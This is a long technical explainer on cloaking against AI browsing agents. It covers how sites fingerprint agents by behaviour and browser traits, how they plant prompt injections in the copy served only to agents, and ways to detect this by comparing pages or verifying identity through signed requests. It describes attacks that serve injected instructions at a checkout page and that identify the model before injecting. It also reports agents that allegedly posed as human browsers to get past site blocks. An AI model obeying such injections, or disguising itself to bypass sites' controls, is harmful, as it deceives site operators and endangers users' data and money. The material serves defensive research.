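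People often paste text too, but how an agent pastes can reveal it. ChatGPT's agent always used Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Command+V. A consistency check could detect this by comparing the keys with the reported platform.

Pointer movement distinguished all seven agents from people. A person's mouse produces a stream of small movements along a curved path. Each agent's pointer jumped to its target, so the page recorded a single movement followed immediately by a click.

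The agents' scrolling was also jumpy. Skyvern and Manus often brought an element into view instantly, which the researchers attribute to their reading the element's location from the page's code. Others, including Claude and Atlas, moved down the page in short steps, perhaps because they had to look at a new screenshot each time. Most agents scrolled for less time and over shorter distances than people, but ChatGPT's agent exceeded the human average on both, so a detection rule based on low scrolling would have missed it.

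### How far the near-perfect score carries

The score of 0.9994 applies to agents, tasks and a website that appeared in the training data. When the researchers trained the classifier on the shopping and forum tasks and tested it on flight booking, its F1 score fell to 0.63. The flight form has date pickers and menus that the other tasks lack, so the same agent behaves differently there.

Adding the browser features brought the score on new tasks back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. But those features came from a handful of test machines, and they would help much less to identify local agents running on thousands of different laptops.

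However, mistaking one agent for another lowers the classifier's F1 score. A cloaker who wants to reach any agent wouldn't care about such mistakes, and telling agents from people should be easier than identifying the specific agent.

The students were also a narrow sample. Some people use password managers that fill in forms instantly, and others navigate by keyboard or with assistive software and hardly move a pointer. A site that treated these habits as proof of an agent would misclassify many of these people.

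### Where the behavioural signal comes from

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector could identify AI agents without measuring their rhythm of pausing while the model works out what to do and then acting in a burst. The study used 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through the Playwright framework. The detector had four features designed to capture this rhythm, and removing all four did not cause it to miss any agents.

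Two simpler features, the frequency of pointer-movement events and the variation in click length, were enough to catch every agent session. Both reflect the automation software, which issues clicks and scrolls as commands, without the stream of events a physical mouse generates. The detector still caught every session when the researchers tried several disguises that made the pointer's path more human. All of these disguises ran within Playwright, so the result may not hold for agents that control the browser in another way.

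The study also shows that existing detectors can miss agents. The researchers trained four detectors to distinguish people from conventional bots, then tested them on the agent sessions. Three detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, while the fourth classified none as human. The problem disappeared when the researchers retrained the detectors with agents as a third category. A company whose detector was trained only on older bots may therefore miss agents until it collects new data.

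The comparison behind these results has a serious weakness. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read articles and logged in to sites. The researchers still caught every agent after removing the most obviously task-dependent features, such as typing speed, but they could not remove every difference between two separately collected sets of recordings. The conventional bots were also simulated, and every agent session used the same model family and framework. FP-Agent is stronger evidence on this point, because people and agents did the same tasks on the same site, and the pointer jumped in all seven products.

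### Anti-bot services against agents

A site's operator can also buy or install a ready-made defence. In an evaluation published in June 2026, Fayolle and colleagues built nine protected test sites and asked each of six agents to open a page and submit a form. The agents ran in 16 configurations, which differed in the model, the location or the use of a stealth mode. The table shows how many configurations got through each defence.

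| Defence | Configurations that got through (of 16) |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | 16 |
| User-Agent filter | 16 |
| Anubis, which makes the browser solve a computational puzzle | 16 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 13 |
| Google reCAPTCHA v3 | 10 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that requires interaction | 4 |
| Cloudflare's two tools with robots.txt and the filter | 10 |
| Prosopo and Anubis with robots.txt and the filter | 4 |

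Anubis stopped simple download tools, which cannot run its puzzle, but any real browser can solve it. The puzzle adds computation to visits but does not test who is visiting.

Prosopo was the most effective single defence, partly because the agents had trouble operating it. Claude for Chrome passed when running Sonnet 4.5, but with Opus 4.5 it found the right part of the challenge and failed to click on it. Since both models date from 2025, newer ones would probably get through more often. ChatGPT's agent solved Prosopo's challenge but got stuck at Turnstile, which kept verifying the browser indefinitely.

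Fayolle and colleagues ran their tests from a university network and found that Cloudflare's free bot blocking let through even the download tool cURL when it identified itself by name. They concluded that the service blocked only traffic from known data centres.

Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq got a similar result when they switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. Six of the seven agents finished their tasks. The exception, Manus, is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. The controls also blocked some requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but those came from the vendors' servers, and the local agents kept working.

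FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but the comparison favours it heavily. The researchers had trained its classifier on the same agents and site, while Cloudflare's free settings have to work on millions of sites without blocking customers. The study did not test Cloudflare's paid detection products, so the result is little evidence of how well they work.

Using an ordinary browser can also help an agent gain access. In *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), a defence that scores visitors in the background consistently accepted an agent working inside a person's signed-in Chrome, but did not reliably accept the others tested.

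An agent can get past every defence and still be recognisable, as OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome did. The operator of a cloaking site has no reason to block an agent they recognise, since they want it to read the page.

### What this means for cloaking

A cloaking site can use behaviour to identify an agent only if the agent stays long enough to produce some. An agent that opens one article, reads the text and leaves may produce none, so the site has to decide what to serve based on the headers, the connection and the browser's properties. A local agent in an unmodified browser is hardest to recognise on this kind of visit.

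An agent that books a flight may spend several minutes on a site and fill in forms on several pages. In the FP-Agent tests, the classifier that used only behaviour kept improving for about three minutes, while the one that also used browser features levelled off after about one. Kang and colleagues point out that the operator can show a harmless first page and choose the later content once the visitor's behaviour has revealed whether it is an agent. A dishonest shop could show the agent genuine products and prices, then add a false instruction at the checkout. By then the agent may also have its user's address and card details, which makes it a more valuable target.

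Identifying the model behind an agent takes longer still. *Known By Their Actions* tested this with 14 models on shopping and research tasks, using only the timing and sequence of their actions. The average F1 score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Guessing at random would be right about 7% of the time. An attacker whose prompt injection works on only one model would therefore want to keep the agent busy long enough to identify its model before using the injection.

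Choudhary and colleagues could detect agents without using the model's pauses, but the most useful features for telling models apart were the time before the first action and the variation in the gaps between actions. Models differ in how long they take to respond, even when the same software carries out their clicks.

That software, often called a harness, also affects the pattern. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, while one trained on both reached an F1 score of 0.74 to 0.81, so an attacker would have to collect examples of each important combination of model and harness. The tests included only agents, so the attacker would first have to tell agents from people by other means.

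### Why neither side keeps its advantage

In the same study, researchers tried two ways of hiding the model. Adding random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers also told every agent to follow a fixed browsing procedure, which lowered the classifier's F1 score on one shopping task from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining raised it to 0.96.

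Detectors can also go out of date without anyone trying to evade them. Several of the tools that Fayolle and colleagues studied changed noticeably within four months. Skyvern's typing speed is a setting in its code, and a vendor that changes such a setting for reasons unrelated to detection could invalidate a classifier that depends on it.

A more thorough disguise can also defeat current detectors. In November, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that the defences they tested largely failed when an agent changed every layer together, but still caught agents that changed only some layers. They also identified the timing between actions as a signal defenders could still use.

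Neither detection nor disguise therefore has a permanent advantage. A disguise protects an agent from cloaking until the site's operator gathers enough new examples to recognise it. The agent's developer may not notice when that happens.

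## Comparing the agent's copy of a page with a person's copy

The operator of a cloaking site can keep finding new ways to recognise agents, but the attack only works if the agent receives something a person would not. A defender can look for that difference by fetching the same address twice, once as an agent and once as a person, and comparing the copies. Unlike disguising the agent, this doesn't require the defender to know which signal the site used to recognise it.

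### How Google compared pages in 2016

Google used this approach against cloaked search results and advertisements long before AI agents were common. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, bought ten cloaking programs on underground forums for $167 to $13,188 each. One came with a blocklist of more than 50 million IP addresses, including those of 30 security companies.

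The researchers then visited web pages with 11 browser profiles, ranging from a simple download program that identified itself as Googlebot to Chrome on a home or mobile connection. Each profile fetched each page three times, which showed how much the page changed on its own. A classifier compared the copies' text, HTML structure, images, network requests, topics and screenshots.

They trained and tested the classifier on 94,946 addresses: 75,079 from popular websites, which they assumed did not cloak, and 19,867 from shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. It was right 95.5% of the time, wrongly flagging 0.9% of the pages from popular websites and missing 18% of the shops. Overall accuracy was high despite the misses because nearly four-fifths of the addresses came from popular websites. Some of the misses were labelling errors, since many of the shops turned out not to cloak.

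Invernizzi and colleagues expected cloakers to adopt increasingly elaborate fingerprinting. They proposed comparing the content that real users' browsers receive, rather than competing with cloakers on fingerprinting. Their figures are ten years old and concern sites that showed the harmful page to people and the harmless one to crawlers. Agent-targeted cloaking reverses this, but a comparison can still reveal the difference.

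### Separating cloaking from ordinary change

Many pages change between two visits because advertisements rotate, headlines move or a clock advances. When Chen and colleagues counted any difference in text as suspicious, they flagged 7.2% of sites even when Chrome fetched both copies. The figure was 7.7% to 8.9% for clients with AI names, so this test could barely distinguish cloaking from ordinary change.

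Their full method works as follows:

1. Fetch the page as Chrome, then under each of the other names in random order, then as Chrome again. Make a third Chrome fetch at a random point in between.
2. Extract the main text from every copy and split it into overlapping sequences of five words.
3. Measure how much the agent's copy differs from the first and last Chrome copies.
4. Subtract the difference between those two Chrome copies, which reflects the page's natural variation.
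5. Flag the page if the result exceeds a threshold set with the spare Chrome fetch.

The difference between two copies, δ, depends on how many five-word sequences they share:

δ = 1 − (sequences in both copies) / (sequences in either copy)

Identical texts have a δ of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a δ of 1. If B₁ and B₂ are the first and last browser copies and A is the agent's copy, the displacement Δ is

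Δ = min(δ(B₁, A), δ(B₂, A)) − δ(B₁, B₂)

Suppose the two browser copies differ by 0.08, and the agent's copy differs from them by 0.35 and 0.31. The displacement is the smaller of the agent's two differences minus the difference between the browser copies, or 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23. This is above the main sweep's threshold of 0.05, so the page would count as altered. Using the smaller value makes it less likely that a headline change partway through the visits will look like special treatment of the agent.

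Displacement works poorly for short additions. If someone inserts a 12-word instruction into a 1,000-word article, 16 new sequences appear and 4 old ones disappear, which gives a δ of only about 0.02. Chen and colleagues therefore use a second measure, excess. It counts the words, including hidden text, in sentences that appear in the agent's copy but in neither browser copy, then subtracts the ordinary turnover between the browser copies. The threshold for excess was between 8 and 16 words, depending on how changeable the page was.

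The spare Chrome fetch shows how often these measures would raise a false alarm. If a site treats an agent exactly like Chrome, the agent's copy should look no more unusual than this spare copy. The researchers analysed the spare copy as if an agent had received it and chose thresholds that would flag it on at most 1% of sites. They set the thresholds on half of the sites and applied them to the other half, where the false-alarm rate was 0.9%.

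### How well the method finds planted changes

To test the method, Chen and colleagues made 37 versions of each of 40 real articles, 1,480 pages in total. One version of each article was the same for everyone. In the others, the server changed the text only for clients with AI names. It removed passages, replaced them or added 12 to 300 words, some of them in comments or invisible characters.

The method found 97% of the changes and flagged none of the unmodified pages. It was weakest on small deletions, detecting only 42% of the cases where the server had removed a tenth of the text. The researchers also tested simpler versions of the method, which show what each part contributes.

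| Version of the method | Planted changes found (%) | False alarms on real sites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.0 | 0.9 |
| Excess only | 89.4 | 0.7 |
| One browser copy instead of two | 77.4 | 0.7 |
| Displacement only | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| Any difference in text | 100 | 7.2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, an agent that visited 100 sites a day would get about one false alarm a day. Fetching flagged pages again can remove many of these. When the researchers returned to flagged pages four to five days later, 90% of the alterations for AI names were still there. Of the 41 pages that the spare Chrome fetch had flagged by chance, only 5 were flagged again.

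Most of the remaining alarms would come from real but harmless differences, since very few of the altered pages contained text written only for AI systems. An agent would therefore need a way to judge differences as well as find them.

The planted test also made the task easier because the server chose which version to send only by the client's name, so every fetch under Chrome's name received the ordinary page. A site that fingerprints its visitors may detect that such a fetch doesn't come from Chrome.

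### When the site recognises the reference fetch

The reference fetch is supposed to obtain a person's copy. If software makes this fetch, the site's scripts may detect the automation and the server may send the malicious page again. Both copies are then poisoned and agree, so the displacement is close to zero. This could be worse than having no check, because the agent might treat the agreement as evidence that the page is safe.

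Suppose an agent runs in an automated browser in a data centre, and the site uses only one kind of signal to recognise it. The source of the reference copy then determines whether a comparison reveals the cloaking.

| Signal that triggers the cloaking | Same browser, renamed Chrome | Another automated browser, on a home connection | The user's own browser, operated by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
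| AI name in the User-Agent | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Data-centre address | Missed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Script tests for automation | Missed | Missed unless the browser passes | Revealed |
| Typing and pointer movement | Missed | Missed unless it imitates a person | Revealed |

Using a different client for the reference fetch can avoid some of these triggers, but it may introduce differences unrelated to cloaking. Search Engine Journal reports that 99 of 274 financial technology companies' home pages delivered less than 80% of their final content to a fetch that ran no scripts. If the agent reads raw HTML and the reference comes from a full browser, more than a third of such pages could look as though the site had withheld text from the agent. For this reason, Chen and colleagues did not compare altered text across different clients. The problem does not arise if the agent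 also uses a full browser, because both copies then include the content that scripts add.

The reference fetch doesn't have to imitate a person perfectly. In the attack Zychlinski describes, the server sends the harmless page to visitors it can't identify, so a reference fetch that the server couldn't classify would be enough to expose the difference. The reference fetch also only has to load the page, whereas an agent may have to click and type for several minutes without being recognised.

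Two requests for the same obscure page within a few seconds can look suspicious. Two of the cloaking services that Invernizzi and colleagues examined could store a visitor's IP address for a limited time and treat a repeat visitor as a crawler. A site that targets agents could record which version of the page it sent to an IP address and send that version again. Fetching the two copies from different networks would prevent this, but the copies might then differ because the site adapts its content to the visitor's location.

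### A copy from the user's real browser

A real person's browser is the hardest reference for a site to recognise because nothing about it is fake. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed two ways to use one. In the first, a search engine attaches to each link in its results a digest (a short summary code) of the page its crawler received. When a user clicks the link, their browser compares the digest with the page that loads and warns them if they differ substantially. In the second, the browser anonymously sends its own digest of the page to the search engine, which fetches the page again if the digests don't match.

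An AI company could adapt the second method by collecting digests from users who agree to share them and comparing these with the pages its agents receive. The difficulties Invernizzi and colleagues identified would remain. A digest may be out of date, and one from a signed-in page could reveal something private. Dishonest participants could send false digests to get a legitimate site removed. Majority voting would help on popular pages, but less popular ones may have too few visitors for a reliable vote, and a page that an attacker promotes only to agents might have no human visitors.

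A digest that ignores ordinary changes to a page will also miss small malicious ones. Invernizzi and colleagues acknowledged that a cloaker could escape detection by adding only a small button or link, though they expected it to attract fewer clicks from people. An attacker who targets an agent may not face that drawback, since a single sentence can carry a prompt injection.

The agent could also open the page in its user's browser to obtain a reference copy. This would reveal the user's IP address, and perhaps their cookies, to a site they never chose to visit. A page loaded in a background tab would also receive no human clicks or scrolling, so the copy would not help against a site that waits for these before changing the page.

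The extra requests take time too. Chen and colleagues made 18 requests per page, at least two seconds apart, which took about a minute. Most of these were for the other names in the study, so an agent with thresholds set in advance could use only three requests, its own and two from a browser. Even so, an agent that read 20 pages to answer a question would have to make 40 extra requests.

Some agents work inside the user's own browser. Both copies then come from the same browser and IP address, so a comparison can reveal only cloaking that depends on how the agent behaves or on traces of its software.

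### Pages that are difficult to compare

**Signed-in pages.** Without the user's session, the reference fetch gets a sign-in form, which differs from the agent's page even if the site isn't cloaking. Sharing the session gives a better reference but opens the page twice as the user, which could mark a message as read or use up a one-time link. The comparison also needs access to any private information on the page. Chen and colleagues left out login and shopping-cart pages and never signed in.

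A shop may vary its prices by the customer's location, device or purchase history. If it offers an agent a hotel room for €120 but shows the reference browser a price of €100, it might be exploiting the agent, or it might be charging that customer more for another reason. Comparing the two fetches can distinguish these explanations only if the fetches match in everything else the shop uses to set its prices.

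Text comparison can also miss a changed price. Changing one number in a 1,000-word page affects at most five of the five-word sequences, which gives a δ of about 0.01. The excess measure may miss the change too, because it ignores sentences that mostly match a browser copy.

Chen and colleagues' method reads only text, so it misses a price or instruction that appears only in an image, even though agents that work from screenshots can read it. Invernizzi and colleagues had encountered cloaking that replaced a single image, and their classifier compared screenshots as well as text. Removing screenshot similarity increased the number of missed sites more than removing any other kind of evidence. But screenshots also change whenever an advertisement does, and the researchers' pixel comparison counted every pixel that differed.

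**Content that changes between visits.** Because the comparison subtracts a page's natural variation, a cloaker can hide differences by changing the page heavily between visits. If two browser copies differ by 0.40 and an agent's copy differs from them by 0.35, the agent's copy has a negative displacement. The excess measure is also less sensitive on such a page, because it subtracts more turnover and has a higher threshold. In the Google study, many of the counterfeit shops that the classifier missed had a similar effect. They returned errors at random, so copies fetched with the same profile differed as much as copies fetched with different ones. The researchers found no sign that the operators were doing this on purpose, but an operator who knew about the comparison could do it deliberately.

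A site can also wait until later in a visit to show the agent different content. Comparing two copies of a shop's front page would not detect a false instruction at the checkout. To check the checkout page, the reference browser would have to repeat the agent's steps, including filling a second shopping cart.

### Crawlers that imitate the intended victim

A security company can search for cloaked pages before any agent visits them, but its crawler has to look like the kind of visitor the attacker wants. *PhishParrot* (2025) describes a system that searches for cloaked phishing sites this way, choosing a new crawler identity for each address.

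The system first makes a simple visit and records the site's registration details, network traffic and HTML. It then searches a database for similar sites and gives a language model up to five cases in which a crawler reached the phishing page and five in which it did not. The model uses these cases to recommend request headers, a country and a type of network, such as a home or mobile connection. The system visits the site again with those settings and passes the result to a phishing detector.

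The researchers tested the system on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025. With the best of three detectors, accuracy rose to 92.7%, from 58.9% when headless Chrome fetched the pages from a US cloud server. Using a plausible user profile chosen at random raised accuracy to only 64.4%, so most of the improvement came from matching the profile to the site. The system recommended 91 profiles, and more than half of its recommendations were for a home connection in Japan. It took about 17 seconds per address and cost a fraction of a cent in model fees.

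*PhishParrot* tries to obtain the malicious page and relies on a detector to identify it, without comparing an agent's copy with a person's. Zychlinski suggests using similar crawlers to defend against agent-targeted cloaking. They would have to imitate AI agents instead of bank customers, which should be easier in one way because an automated browser already resembles an agent. A prompt-injection detector could replace the phishing detector.

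However, the system started with only 624 successful and 1,223 failed visits to learn from, and researchers know of very few sites that cloak against agents. It also adjusts only the headers and the network, so it wouldn't reliably pass a site's checks if the site examines the browser with scripts or waits for particular behaviour.

Zychlinski also suggests decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to get them to use or send data they shouldn't. Decoys don't need a reference copy of the page because they detect the request itself.

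### Tools that compare responses

A few open-source tools already make simple comparisons. Tirith, a command-line security program, fetches a URL under six user-agent names, including Chrome, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User, and compares the responses. AI coding agents can call this check as a tool before they act, but the user has to install Tirith and the agent has to choose to call the check.

Tirith's check in *cloaking.rs* uses one HTTP client for all six User-Agent names and runs no scripts, so it can detect cloaking based on the User-Agent but not on script fingerprinting. It removes scripts, styles and some security tokens, then reports high-severity cloaking if the words that differ from the single Chrome copy total more than ten characters, a threshold that a rotating headline could exceed.

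Tirith's code also ignores the response's status when it compares the text, so it reports cloaking if a site sends ChatGPT-User a short error page. About a fifth of popular sites refuse requests that use that name. A warning is therefore a reason to look at the two copies, not proof of an attack.

content-parity (2026) leaves the judgement to the user. It fetches a page under several identities, with and without a cryptographic signature, and prints what each one received. In the example in its documentation, one of the differences is the text "51 ms", which looks like a loading time and illustrates how much harmless variation a user may have to sort through.

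No vendor appears to have documented an agent product that makes this comparison while it browses. After its cloaking test on Atlas, SPLX noted that nothing had checked whether the crawled résumé matched the public one. Chen and colleagues recommended that AI search services also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in their own copy. They listed testing this defence as future work.

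The closest documented practice checks a page's address instead of its content. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that before an agent loads a link automatically, the company checks whether an independent web index already contains that exact address. If it doesn't, the agent must try another site or the user gets a warning. The check is meant to stop attackers from smuggling private data out inside a web address. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to navigation in Atlas. A cloaked page at a well-known public address would pass, and OpenAI states that the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

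## Proving an agent's identity instead of hiding it

Comparing two copies of a page usually still relies on disguise, because the comparison fails if the site recognises both requests as automated. A developer can instead have the agent prove which service it belongs to. This is meant to get honest agents into sites that would otherwise turn them away as possible impostors, but it does not hide them from cloaking sites.

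### How an agent signs its requests

Anyone can copy a User-Agent, and cloud IP addresses are reassigned and often shared by several companies. Cloudflare therefore proposed in May 2025 that bots sign their requests cryptographically, a method now known as Web Bot Auth.

The method uses a pair of keys. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to create signatures. Anyone can check those signatures with the public key, but nobody can create them with it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current protocol. Suppose an agent whose operator owns `agent.example` visits a shop at `shop.example`:

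1. In advance, the operator publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed location on `agent.example`.
2. For each request, the agent assembles the text it will sign. This must include the shop's domain or the full address of the page, as well as the location of the agent's own key directory. The agent adds the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier calculated from the public key, and the label `web-bot-auth`.
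3. The agent signs this text with the private key and sends the request with three extra headers. `Signature` contains the signature, `Signature-Input` lists what it covers, and `Signature-Agent` says where to find the public key.
4. The shop's server fetches the public key from that location, unless it already has a recent copy. A company such as Cloudflare can do this on the shop's behalf.
5. The server checks the signature against the key and the expiry time. If anyone has altered a signed part of the request, the check fails.

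If the check succeeds, the shop knows that the signature came from someone with a key published at `agent.example`. It can recognise the same agent on later visits, even after the operator replaces the key, because the directory's location stays the same.

A signature that covers only the shop's domain is valid for every page there until it expires, so anyone who obtains a copy of the request can reuse the signature. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether someone has already used a signature. An agent can also sign the path of the page, which limits reuse to that page. If a thief steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from the directory, but servers with a saved copy will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh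 it.

An agent that signs its requests can still use Chrome's name in its User-Agent, followed by its own. The browser name helps the site send a page that displays properly, and the signature identifies the service making the request.

Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. Each site still has to decide which domains to trust.

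### Standards status and adoption

Web Bot Auth builds on a general standard from February 2024 for signing web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for bot authentication in October 2025. The group's charter scheduled a finished specification for April 2026, but the group only adopted its first draft on 1 September, so the protocol may still change.

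Companies started using it long before then. Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme in July 2025 and added a category for "signed agents" that August. Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for joining: an end user generally directs the agent, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and the agent follows Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT's agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Visa and Mastercard use Web Bot Auth to authenticate shopping agents that register with them, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

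Google is more cautious. Its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that only some of its agent's requests carry a signature. Rijo reports that Google advises site operators to keep checking IP addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement.

An agent and a site need no prior relationship in principle, but an operator who wants Cloudflare to treat its traffic as verified has to register its key directory with the company. Cloudflare employs one of the draft's two authors, protects a large share of popular websites, and runs a service through which sites can charge crawlers for access. It could therefore gain considerable power over which agents can use the web. Under its IETF charter, the working group is supposed to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", but the protocol cannot prevent site operators from all delegating the decision to the same company.

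### How much proof of identity helps

About a fifth of popular sites refuse a client that merely claims to be an AI agent. To test whether these sites would admit a real one, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's own fetcher to request 326 pages. It used the same name as their test client, Claude-User, but its requests came from an address that Anthropic publishes.

Sites had refused to serve 180 of these pages to the test client. The real fetcher received 77% of those. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%. The rest were errors. The fetcher also received 95% of 60 pages that the test client had received.

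This suggests that most of the sites refused the test client because it had not proved it was Claude-User, not because they block Claude-User. But the fetcher also used different software from the test client, which may have affected the result. The test covers only one vendor, whose fetcher the sites could verify by its address. Chen and colleagues could not sign requests as a vendor, so they did not test whether signatures would get the same access. The 77% measures only whether the fetcher got in, not whether it received the page a person would see.

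A site's published rules are a poor guide to whether it will refuse an agent. In 88% of fetcher refusals, robots.txt did not forbid the fetcher. In the main sweep, robots.txt forbade on-demand fetchers on 7% of sites, but 62% of the sites that forbade a fetcher served it anyway, perhaps relying on the fetcher to obey. Chen and colleagues conclude that the refusals mostly reflect rules against impersonation.

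It is therefore fairly easy for a large vendor with its own address range to identify its agents honestly. A small developer or research group has no such range, and buying one is expensive. Meunier and Major add that a purchased range may have a bad reputation from its previous users. With Web Bot Auth, a developer needs only a domain and a key, which is why Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests over lists of approved addresses. The developer would still need to persuade sites to trust that domain.

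### When an agent poses as a person's browser

A developer may make an agent identify itself as Chrome to avoid cloaking, but the same change also gets the agent past many sites' refusals to serve agents. The headers are identical in both cases, so a site's operator cannot use them to determine the developer's motive.

The HTTP standard discourages this kind of disguise. As Cloudflare points out, the standard lets a server assume that a client posing as another browser wants the response meant for that browser. An agent worried about cloaking does want that response, but a site's operator may have good reasons to treat agents differently. Agents can generate a lot of traffic, they don't look at advertisements, and some operators want to charge for automated access.

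In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to evade sites' rules. It alleged that when sites blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, the company kept crawling with an ordinary Chrome user agent. Perplexity denied this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken Browserbase's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer somebody's question acts for that person, unlike a crawler that collects pages in bulk.

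Signatures would not necessarily have settled the dispute, because a company could sign its declared traffic and send other requests unsigned. A valid signature can link a request to a service, but the site would need other evidence to determine whether an unsigned request came from the same company.

PPC Land reports that Amazon later sued Perplexity, alleging that it posed as human users to get its shopping agent past blocks. The article also describes a December 2025 test in which a DataDome researcher asked xAI's chatbot Grok to fetch one web page. The site received 16 requests from 12 IP addresses, some belonging to home and mobile networks. No request included the name Grok or xAI. DataDome sells bot detection, and a single test does not show how often Grok did this.

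Attackers also impersonate AI agents. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from Cequence, another security vendor. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying out stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times as many as Cequence counted from genuine agents across five industries that week. Admitting clients by name alone would have let the attackers in, and blocking the name would have turned away real agents too, but requiring a signature could separate the two.

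In Cequence's second case, a genuine agent presented itself as a desktop browser. It appeared on a telecom company's sites in September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, and within three weeks it was making 19,000 to 32,000 requests a day. It signed in to accounts, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

Each request might have looked ordinary on its own, but a browser update exposed the traffic as automated. The telecom company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, whereas about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated thousands of browsers. It was classified as automated but harmless and allowed to continue under monitoring.

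A developer has a stronger case for disguising an agent when a site would admit it but might deceive it than when the site has refused it. The developer can apply this distinction to the two-copy comparison by having the agent make its first request under its own name, accept any refusal, and fetch the reference copy in disguise only if the site has served it a page. Some operators would still object to the second request, but it doesn't obtain a page that the site has refused to give the agent.

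### How proof of identity helps a cloaker

Web Bot Auth lets an honest site admit an honest agent, but it also lets a malicious site identify that agent and target it. Ordinary browsers do not send Web Bot Auth signatures, so an attacker who serves a malicious page only in response to signed requests runs almost no risk of showing it to a person. A partial disguise would leave the attacker unsure whether the visitor was an agent, but a signature removes that doubt.

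The signature also identifies a service, which often narrows down which model is reading the page. An attacker with a prompt injection that works on one company's models could use it on the first request, without waiting to identify the model from the agent's behaviour.

Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the protocol's uses. Such content is often harmless, but the protocol authenticates only the visitor and gives the agent no way to check whether that content is deceptive.

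Signatures can also prevent outside researchers from detecting cloaking. A researcher can name a test client ChatGPT-User but cannot sign its requests with OpenAI's private key. If a site serves its malicious page only to requests with a valid OpenAI signature, outside researchers will see only the harmless page. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their sweep could have missed this kind of cloaking, because they could observe it only through the one Anthropic fetcher they tested.

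The vendor could still investigate by signing its test visits with the same key as its users' agents and making the two behave alike. An attacker could not tell them apart, so every attack on a user's agent would carry some risk of discovery. If the test agents had a separate key, attackers could exclude them. The vendor could also let outside auditors send requests through its systems.

Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces a system that monitors whether identified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests. The system does not evaluate what sites send to the bots.

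An agent can reduce its exposure by signing selectively, ideally only for sites its operator already trusts, such as a bank or an established shop. The protocol lets a site request a signature, but signing on every request is riskier because malicious sites can send requests too. Even without a signature, an agent may still be recognisable from its browser or behaviour.

### Signed pages and records of what a site sent

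A site could also sign the pages it sends. This wouldn't stop cloaking, because a dishonest operator can sign both the version it sends to people and the version it sends to agents. The agent already knows which site a page came from, since the encrypted connection authenticates the server.

A signed page would be more useful as evidence than an unsigned one. On an encrypted connection, the agent and the server share the keys that protect the page's contents, so the agent could forge a recording of what it received. If the site signs the page with a private key that the agent does not have, the agent can show the signed page to others as proof that the site sent it.

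Meunier and Major describe this kind of signature for the file that contains an agent's public keys. The signature covers the domain, a digest of the file's contents, and the times of signing and expiry. A site could sign ordinary pages the same way. If it then sent an agent one price and a person another, the two signed copies would prove that it had sent both, but not that it intended to cheat the agent, since shops also vary prices for other reasons.

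Cloakers have no reason to sign pages that could be used as evidence against them, so agents would have to be more suspicious of unsigned pages, which currently make up nearly the whole web.

A public log could reveal some cloaking without anyone exchanging copies. The site would publish a digest of each page in the log, and an agent would check that its copy matched. If the site logged a second version for agents, anyone could see that two versions existed. This would suit pages that should be identical for everyone, such as terms of service or the programming documentation falsified on Zychlinski's test site, but not a news site's front page, a personalised shop or an email inbox.

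An agent can keep a record of what it received, without the site's cooperation, by saving each page with the time and the request that produced it. If a user follows a cited link and finds something different, the saved copy can show that the agent reported the page accurately. However, outsiders would have to trust the vendor not to have altered the copy. The agent may also have acted on a false page before anyone checks the copy, and saved pages may contain private information.

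Other proposals focus on recording an agent's actions. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends that services issue a receipt whenever an agent does something important for a person, so that the person can challenge the action. A receipt for a €120 hotel room would show what the agent bought, but not whether a false claim led it to choose that hotel.

### Cloudflare's work on trusted delegation

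A signature can show that a request came from ChatGPT's agent without revealing which user sent it. If one user attacks a site, its operator may block the whole service. Cloudflare warns that this would also shut out people who only want to order a pizza.

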